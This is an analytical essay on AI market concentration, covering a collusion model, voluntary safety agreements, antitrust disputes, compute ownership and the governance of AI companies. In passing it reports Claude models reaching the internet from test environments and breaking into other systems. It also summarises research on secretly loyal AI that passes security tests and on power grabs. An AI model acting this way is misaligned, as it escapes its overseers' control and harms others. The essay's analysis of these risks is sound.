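In the textbook model of a lasting agreement, *N* identical firms share a market and choose each period whether to keep to the agreement. While they all do, they earn a total profit of *M* per period, or *M*/*N* each. A firm that cheats earns all of *M* for that period, but the others then retaliate, and no firm earns anything after that.

Let δ be the value a firm puts on a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *M*/(*N*(1 − δ)), while cheating is worth *M*. A firm therefore keeps its word if

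δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.50, three need 0.67 and six need 0.83. The gain from cheating is the same in a group of any size, but each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose.

For AI developers, δ depends mostly on how likely it is that there will be a next period. If a period is a month, and each month there is a 5% chance that a breakthrough settles the race for good, then δ is about 0.95, which is high enough to sustain an agreement even among six developers. If developers could see immediately what their rivals were doing, the difference between three and six developers would hardly matter.

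The number of developers matters more when breaches are hidden. If a breach stays secret for *k* months, the developer that cheats takes the whole profit for all *k* months, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*. With a δ of 0.95, an agreement between two developers can survive if they discover breaches within about 13 months. The limit falls to just under eight months for three developers and three and a half for six. Developers sometimes keep finished models private for months, so a breach could realistically stay hidden that long, which would threaten an agreement among six developers much more than one among three.

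If the breach itself wins the race, the others can no longer retaliate, and no value of δ will hold even two developers together.

Real firms also have unequal shares of the profit. A firm with a share *s* needs a δ of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest firm has the most reason to cheat. With shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, the smallest needs a δ of 0.95. If the leader absorbs it, the smaller of the remaining two needs only 0.65. A licensing-and-hiring deal that removes the weakest lab would therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, assuming that lab could otherwise take the whole market by cheating. A lab without the chips for its next model, such as Poolside, could not do so.

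The condition shows when an agreement can last, but not whether companies will make one, and it leaves out companies that never joined. Still, in laboratory markets, pairs of sellers collude more often than groups of four, which supports the general idea that agreement is easier among fewer companies.

### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect unreleased model weights against theft, and publish their models' capabilities and limits. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound.

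The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Nvidia, Cohere and Scale AI, and Apple followed in 2024.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score the 16 signatories' compliance in 2025. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public.

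Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum a few days after the White House event, partly to develop common safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is some of the better evidence that a small group can agree to more than a large one, because telling a rival about a weakness in your own model takes more trust than publishing a general policy, and all six members agreed to do it. But the members had already chosen to work together on safety, so they might have reached the same agreement in a larger group.

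The broadest agreement came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the first White House group, as well as Mistral, xAI, Zhipu, Samsung and the Emirati company G42. Four others, including Nvidia and 01.AI, signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

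That promise is stronger than any in the White House commitments, and the largest group made it, contrary to what the textbook model might suggest. The likely reason is that signing required little, since each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. By METR's count in 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. According to Nong, several of the leading companies had abandoned or weakened their promises to pause by 2026, and the Seoul commitments provided no penalty for doing so.

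Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, so the number of signatories matters much less than in a purely voluntary agreement.

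### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes much of its text.

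The signatories accepted four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team verifies that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
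4. An independent committee of the board oversees the staff and the auditors and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

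The Accord is more specific about oversight than the 2023 commitments, which involved outside testers but no auditor of a company's whole system of controls and no board committee. It is weaker than the Seoul text on holding models back, because none of the four layers contains a level of risk at which a company must do so. Gan notes that it also has no penalties and no limit on speed.

People who welcomed the Accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a formal version of self-regulation.

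The six signatories are a poor match for the set of frontier developers. Of the five developers within six months of the best public model in December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed, but Amazon and Moonshot had not. Nvidia signed even though its models were some way behind. Microsoft did not sign, although it had joined all the earlier efforts. It isn't clear whether Microsoft and Amazon declined or weren't asked.

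| Agreement | Companies | Main promises | If a company breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, share information about risks, publish limits | No specific penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4, later 6 | Develop common practices; share threats and vulnerabilities (from 2025) | Terms of the sharing agreement are private |
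| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish risk thresholds; don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | No specific penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight, regular meetings | No penalty; "morally binding" |

A company that breaks a public promise may face legal action. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and falsely claiming that a model was audited might count as deception. But phrases such as "robust internal controls" are so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

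### Whether the deals removed a party or a promise

Inflection is the only one of the four absorbed labs that signed any of these agreements. Suleyman represented it at the White House in July 2023, where Microsoft made the same promises on the same day. Eight months later, he and most of the team were at Microsoft. The deal therefore moved the researchers from one signatory to another without ending any of the promises.

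Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after its team had left. It promised not to build a model that was too dangerous, but it had already lost most of the people who could have built one. METR did not count it among the companies that had published a framework. The number of signatories can therefore stay the same while the number of companies whose promises matter falls.

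Inflection's promises may never have restricted it much. The 2023 commitments on testing and reporting covered only models that surpassed everything already released, and even Inflection-2.5 fell slightly short of GPT-4. But the deal removed a possible party to later agreements. If Inflection had caught up, a slowdown in 2026 would have needed its consent as well.

Adept, Character.AI and Poolside had signed none of the agreements, whereas Amazon, Google and Nvidia had all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments by the time of the Poolside deal. In these three deals, researchers moved to a company that had signed the commitments or soon would. If the commitments have any effect, the deals slightly increased the share of the field's researchers working under them. But the teams that went to Microsoft and Amazon now work for companies outside the 2026 Accord, so the gain depends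 on which agreement affects what companies do.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

In early September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown of AI development and an exemption from antitrust rules against competitors working together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he warned AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

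Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, responded on 15 September. Giving a personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In Ferguson's view, they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The administration made the same complaint with the phrase "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers.

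This objection is persuasive because it combines a slowdown by the leading developers with new regulations that hold back smaller rivals. A slowdown alone would be an odd way for the leaders to protect their position, because it would give everyone else time to catch up. With the regulations as well, they could save money on training runs while their customers kept paying for models that improved more slowly.

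AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (21 September 2026) reports that customers have sued the four companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is some evidence against the allegation, though it would not reflect an agreement about future models.

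Opposition also came from people who want tighter control of large technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. One of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

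### What developers can already do together

The legality of an agreement between AI developers under American antitrust law depends on what they agree to do. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most joint research and technical standards, but they usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the benefits. Sharing a test for biological risks would carry less legal risk than a promise by three companies not to release a better model before June, which courts could well see as a limit on output.

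A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to calling competition itself harmful, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. The case for a coordinated slowdown is similar, since its supporters believe that competition makes developers move too fast. A company that wants to join one therefore has a real reason to seek legal protection, even if it would also benefit commercially.

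In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is more optimistic about other kinds of collective safety work. Miller argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because American law already offers several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

| Route | What it allows | Would it cover a joint slowdown? |
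|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Any delay a company chooses for itself | No, but one company can set an example |
| Registered joint research or standards work | Common tests and safety research, with lower damages if a court later objects | Generally not |
| Review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue over a plan | Possibly, but customers could still sue |
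| Joint lobbying for a law | Competitors may ask the government together for rules on pace | Yes, once the government imposes the rules |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Government-sponsored cooperation for national defence, with a defence against antitrust claims | Possibly, if officials approve it |

The review letter offers weak protection because private plaintiffs can still sue under American antitrust law for three times their losses. This helps explain why companies asked for a broad exemption, even though a favorable letter might have been easier to get. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, and the government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An administration that talks about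 AI companies trying to keep out competitors seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement, though a serious incident could change its mind.

Anthropic's training delay in November took the first route. It needed no exemption, but it didn't oblige any rival to slow down.

### Why a small group looks like a cartel

The same conditions that help developers agree on safety also help companies fix prices. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, officials can object to a merger because it makes coordination among the remaining companies more likely. Anyone who hopes that having fewer AI developers will make it easier for them to slow down is relying on that same coordination.

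The share of developers that join an agreement also affects how much it can harm customers. If four of twenty equally good developers agreed to release models more slowly, customers could go to the other sixteen, so the agreement would do them little harm, but it would also do little for safety. If four of five agreed, both effects would be much larger. A slowdown big enough to reduce the danger will therefore nearly always worry a competition authority.

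This suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme on pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents, supposedly to spread cleaner technology. The department alleged that they used the programme to delay installing better equipment, so that none of them would gain an advantage by installing it early. They settled the case that year.

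AI developers could do something similar. In Amodei's account, Anthropic's practices spread because companies compete to look responsible. If the six signatories of the Accord settle on one standard at their regular meetings, a company that would have done more may decide the standard is enough. Agreements that set a minimum and leave everyone free to exceed it carry less of this risk than agreements on a common practice. An agreement on pace is harder to design that way, because its purpose is to stop companies from going faster than the others.

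Governments can ease the problem by sending officials to the meetings, publishing what the companies decide and checking whether a delay has a safety reason. Their involvement also makes the number of developers less important, because a regulator can bind twenty companies almost as easily as five. The UK's CMA or the European Commission could still object to an agreement that the US government had approved, so developers that sell worldwide would want more than an American exemption.

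### What explains the agreements so far

The number of developers does little to explain what companies have agreed to. Seven companies signed in 2023, 16 in Seoul and six in 2026, and the smaller groups didn't consistently make stronger promises. The number of frontier developers also grew between the first White House commitments and the Accord, which might have made a slowdown harder but didn't prevent another joint statement.

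Government involvement explains the timing better. The White House organised both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 Accord, and the British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit. Official preferences also influenced the content. In 2023 companies expected regulation to follow and wrote their promises to last until it did. In 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and two weeks before the signing the FTC chair had criticised the idea of an exemption. Given these positions, a limit on speed in the Accord would have been surprising.

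Newsday reported that Trump signed an executive order in June setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. He had postponed an earlier signing because of concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The Accord's clause about models that hack in unintended ways almost certainly comes from incidents that developers disclosed before the signing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The 2023 commitments, which companies wrote when fake images were a more immediate worry, had a section on marking AI-generated content instead.

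Shared beliefs are a weaker explanation. Several leaders described the danger in unusually similar terms that September. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus for investors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that trust and innovation were not in conflict, which does not support slowing down. All six could sign a text about audits because it didn't require them to settle that disagreement.

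The number of developers might still matter for a stricter agreement that costs its members money and requires them to detect cheating. No such agreement exists, so the textbook condition can't be tested against the record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would already be a small group by any standard in the theory or the experiments. If they wanted such an agreement, the main obstacle would be the law, so removing another American startup would not help them much.

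Developers abroad also limit how long an American slowdown could last. If the American companies stopped and Moonshot continued at the Americans' old pace, it would catch up within roughly three to ten months, depending on which benchmarks measure its lag more accurately. It would probably take somewhat longer with nobody ahead to learn from. Any longer pause would need Moonshot's cooperation or a deal between the American and Chinese governments. Licensing-and-hiring deals between American companies don't change that.

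## Who controls advanced AI when fewer firms build it

The voluntary agreements leave each AI company free to decide what to train and when to release it, so it matters a lot who makes those decisions. At most of the leading American developers, a few people hold about half the votes or choose most of the board. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips. The licensing-and-hiring deals added slightly to this concentration, but other causes account for most of it.

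Control can mean power over compute, over a company (through votes, board seats and founders' shares) or over the training and release of a particular model. A company can have a lot of one kind of control and very little of another. For example, Google owns many of the chips Anthropic uses and nearly 14% of Anthropic's shares, but those shares carry no ordinary voting rights.

### Who owns the chips

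Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

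The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in December 2025, roughly a third of what Google owned. Google used the rest for its other products or rented it to customers, including Anthropic, one of its main rivals. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and their cloud partners owned nearly all of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Until SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major standalone developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

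A cloud company could pressure a lab by raising prices, refusing to renew a contract or serving its own researchers first when chips are scarce, but it would lose a very large customer. Labs protect themselves by renting from several companies. OpenAI mostly uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic mostly uses Google and Amazon and has recently added SpaceX. But moving between suppliers takes work, because software written for one kind of chip doesn't necessarily run on another.

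Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has signed chip and compute contracts worth about $800 billion. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At that rate, spending $800 billion would take about 45 years, so Anthropic is counting on enormous growth. If the growth doesn't come, it will have to ask its suppliers for easier terms.

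Some of those suppliers are also Anthropic's lenders and shareholders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Broadcom and Anthropic need each other while Anthropic is growing, but the suppliers would have much more power over Anthropic in a downturn.

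Governments also have power over compute, because chips sit in buildings that officials can inspect, tax or close. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The US government could therefore restrict most of the world's supply, no matter which companies own it.

### What the cloud companies got for their money

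In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic.

The cloud companies received large stakes and a share of some revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained consultation rights, exclusive or preferential treatment, and possible influence through board seats. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Cloud companies could also see some of the labs' intellectual property, finances and performance data, which might help them build competing models. The contracts left open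 the possibility of a cloud company later buying its partner.

These findings deserve a lot of weight because the staff had read confidential contracts. However, the staff combined or anonymised many of the details and warned that not every term applied to every partnership. Readers can't tell, for example, whether Amazon had a right to be consulted about Anthropic's decisions. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) noted that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain.

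Since then the sums have grown, but some of the cloud companies' rights have shrunk. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which keeps it as a customer for years.

Anthropic's investors have even less formal power for their money. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, the company projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). A contract caps Google's stake at 15%, according to court documents (Fortune, 2026). Amazon and Google hold shares that carry votes only where the law requires them.

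They also have other kinds of influence. Sales through cloud marketplaces, mostly run by the same companies, brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If a marketplace stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would lose a lot of money, though customers who wanted Claude would probably find another way to buy it.

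Even so, none of these companies appears able to dictate Anthropic's decisions, so it counts as an independent developer. Its decision to delay a training run in November 2026 is consistent with this, since companies that rent it chips and own its shares had some reason to want it to keep going. OpenAI and Google probably count as independent too. Moonshot is harder to judge because the terms of Alibaba's large stake are not public.

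### Votes, boards and founders' shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

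Anthropic's founders wanted safety commitments written into the company's structure because laws and norms did not yet restrain AI developers much, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and in October 2026 there were four, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

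A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares if most of the founders can't agree how to use it, and the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

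Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the share numbers Lichtenberg gives, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. The special share would still give them a majority of the votes. They had no extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, so control became more concentrated as ownership spread.

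This arrangement protects Anthropic from an investor who wants it to cut corners. It also leaves outside shareholders unable to replace trustees or founders who start making bad decisions. The investment firm Variant points out this general drawback of separating control from money in *AI Governance*.

Small groups control most of the other large American developers as well. The table covers the five that use the most compute.

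| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute | Who has most power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google | Google's founders, with about half the votes |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Google, Amazon | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
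| Meta | 1.0 million | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half the votes |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |

OpenAI's non-profit has the most explicit power over individual models. It can halt a release on safety grounds, and it alone can appoint the directors of the for-profit company, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security questions. But the non-profit was largely supervising itself when the restructuring took effect, because nearly the same people sat on both boards, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

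A hiring offer can defeat a board with full legal control, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

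Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, in a paper summarised by Fortune (2026), study companies that give a body the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. Only three companies have ever done this: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. One of the three arrangements ended in failure and another has already had a crisis. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a charter will work under pressure.

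### Inflection before and after its deal

Inflection was a public benefit corporation too. When it launched its chatbot, Pi, in 2023, it said in *An Inflection point* that it had "a legal obligation" to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of other people. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, answered to its board. Microsoft and Nvidia were among its investors, and Suleyman's co-founder Reid Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft.

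Before March 2024, Suleyman and Inflection's board could decide whether to train a larger model and when to release it. They needed investors' money and other companies' chips, so they faced outside pressure. But if Microsoft had wanted Inflection to release a model early, it would have had to persuade them.

After the deal, Suleyman reported to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's management decided how many chips the team received, whether to release its models and which products used them. Microsoft is not a public benefit corporation, so the legal duty Inflection had described did not apply to the team's new employer.

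Inflection kept its duty as a public benefit corporation but no longer had the people to build a frontier model. A later Inflection AI press release still named Hoffman as chairman. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that public benefit status, with the board's support, let the company make choices that were better for society, though by then those choices concerned business software.

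The loss was probably smaller in practice than it sounds. Variant notes that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the 15 years since the first law of this kind, partly because companies write their missions too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they generally must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. A member of the public who thought Inflection had released a dangerous chatbot would have had little chance of using its charter in court.

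The duty also didn't stop Inflection's board from agreeing to the deal. Directors who must balance several interests can defend almost any reasonable compromise, and the deal repaid investors and kept Pi running. Microsoft may even be more accountable in some respects, because no founder controls its votes, it has to disclose more to the public, and regulators watch it more closely. The important change was that the deal reduced the number of separate decisions. When Suleyman ran Inflection, the two companies could disagree about whether a model was ready, but now Nadella can settle the question for both teams.

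### How a small group could take power

Most concern about concentrated control is about AI much more capable than today's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that such systems could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and those people can refuse or warn others. AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking could do much of their work. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

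- A head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project trains systems to be secretly loyal, such as Forethought's example of military robots that pass security tests but serve someone other than their official commanders.
- A few people inside a company or government keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power before anyone else has anything comparable.

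Having several developers does most to reduce the risk from one group having exclusive access to advanced AI. If a rival has a similar model two months later, the group has only two months to turn its advantage into lasting power, and outsiders will then have similar tools for detecting and resisting it. Having several suppliers also limits the damage from AI systems with secret loyalties. If an army buys a quarter of its AI systems from each of four companies, one dishonest company can corrupt only a quarter of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

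Having more developers offers less protection against a head of state who demands loyal AI. A government can put pressure on five companies at once, and the heads of six developers signed the same White House document on one day in September 2026. Refusal is still more likely with more companies, because a president who wants help from a single national project needs only its leadership to give in.

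More developers also mean more people who could try to seize power. If the leaders of each company had a 2% chance of ever trying, the chance that someone tries would be about 4% with two companies and nearly 10% with five. Five companies would then be safer only if the extra rivals reduced an attempt's chance of success by about 60%. That seems likely if the rivals are close behind and willing to resist, but a company a year behind might not help at all.

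Nobody has tested this argument, and the AI systems it requires don't exist yet. A dominant developer could also use less dramatic methods with existing technology, such as lobbying or quietly shaping what a popular assistant tells its users. Competition limits these methods because users and politicians can turn to other companies.

### The case for fewer developers

There are also good arguments for having fewer frontier developers. A government or criminal group that wants to steal a frontier model needs to break into only one company, and will presumably choose the one with the worst security. Each additional frontier developer gives thieves another target and another group of employees they might bribe. If a startup's researchers move to Google, the startup no longer has a frontier model to steal.

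Each developer also chooses its own safeguards against misuse, so a person who wants help with a cyberattack can look for the developer with the weakest ones. In some of the racing models, having more developers leads to more haste and more separate chances of an accident.

Fewer companies would probably be easier to supervise. An agency with 20 qualified inspectors could assign 10 to each of two companies but only 4 to each of five. But a company that supplies half of a government's AI is very hard to punish. Inspectors might find a serious problem and still be unable to get anyone to act on it, because shutting down the system would disrupt the army or the tax office.

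*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares these arguments for the extreme case in which Western countries combine their work into one project, probably with heavy US government involvement.

They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers but are unsure about its effect on China. A single project could pool chips and researchers and pull further ahead, which might either persuade China that racing was pointless or frighten it into racing harder. Bureaucracy could also slow the project and shrink the lead.

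Merging frontier AI developers into a single project would leave thieves fewer targets, though the remaining one would be uniquely valuable. The security case for merging depends on how many projects a government can protect well. If it can provide excellent security to three, combining them adds much less. A merger would also be slow, while governments could help each company install the same security now.

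The comparison is more one-sided on power, because a single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, and its leaders and the government could withhold new capabilities from everyone else. Forethought summarises the two researchers' overall view as "very unclear", with a tentative guess that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. They called the work a rough research note and thought it more useful to improve whichever kind of project exists than to push for a single one.

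That seems a sensible reading of weak evidence, but it applies less to licensing-and-hiring deals than to a national project. Going from five independent developers to four removes one target for thieves and one possible check on the others, and neither change is large. The danger from concentrated power rises much more steeply when two developers become one and no outsider has comparable AI. The security benefits don't rise in the same way, because most of them come from protecting each lab properly.

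### Whether open weights and public shares spread control

Releasing a model's weights gives other people both access to the model and control over how they use it. Anyone with enough chips can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. If a company shut a group of customers out of its online service, those customers could keep using any open-weight model they had already downloaded.

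Users of an open-weight model have no say over how the developer trains the next one, or whether it releases that model's weights. They also need computers to run the model, and many will rent them from the companies that own most of the world's chips. Outside researchers can check the weights for secret loyalties, which they can't do with a closed model, though current methods might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

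The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by some months, so they can't prevent a group from having exclusive access at the frontier, but they can shorten the period in which that access matters. They also spread dangerous abilities. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same model to find weaknesses, but they then have to get millions of people to install the fix.

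Poolside's deal shows that a change in the number of developers may have little effect on access to open models, since its engineers moved from one developer of open-weight models to another. People who want a free American model may end up with a better one, but one fewer company will be deciding what goes into such models.

Selling shares to the public spreads much less control. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. They can profit if the company does well, and they gain some legal protections and a great deal of information, since a listed company has to publish its finances and risks. The public knows about Anthropic's supplier contracts and voting rights largely because of its listing. This information helps journalists and regulators, but it doesn't let shareholders stop a model release.

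Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may spread the profits from AI to people who would never buy stock, but it doesn't give them a say in the company, because its shares carry no ordinary votes either.

Shareholders have more formal power at Microsoft and Amazon, where ordinary shares carry votes and no founder has a majority. Even there, they can't order management to delay a model. They can vote against directors or propose a resolution, but that takes months, and a company can decide in an afternoon to release a model.

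### How much the deals added

The deals had almost no effect on who owns compute. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would be about 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming Google's 5 million were a quarter of the total. The cluster Poolside lost would have been about 0.5%, and CoreWeave would have owned it. Inflection's chips would have been a larger share in early 2024, but still far too small to explain the eight-point rise in the five largest owners' share. That share rose because those companies bought chips faster than everyone else.

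Control over AI companies also has causes that predate the licensing-and-hiring deals or are separate from them. Zuckerberg and Google's founders had their voting power long before 2024, and the cloud companies had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic before any of the deals. Anthropic's founders gained their special share because of the company's stock-market listing. None of the absorbed labs had a stake or a vote in any of the leading developers.

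The deals gave Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia control over what four capable teams train and release. These companies already had a great deal of power over chips, cloud services or both. Most of the absorbed labs would probably have fallen behind anyway, so the lasting loss at the frontier is likely to be less than one independent decision-maker. The loss is larger if smaller developers count, because even a lab some way behind can offer customers an alternative and employ people who understand the technology well enough to challenge the leaders.

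Licensing-and-hiring deals may also affect labs that haven't made one. A charter binds a company but not its researchers, and the Inflection deal showed that a larger firm can hire a lab's researchers without taking on the charter's duties. Anthropic's trustees can choose most of its directors, but they can't stop its staff from resigning. A mass move to a larger firm is unlikely while employees own shares in a successful company. It is much more likely at a smaller lab that has promised to put safety first and is running out of money.

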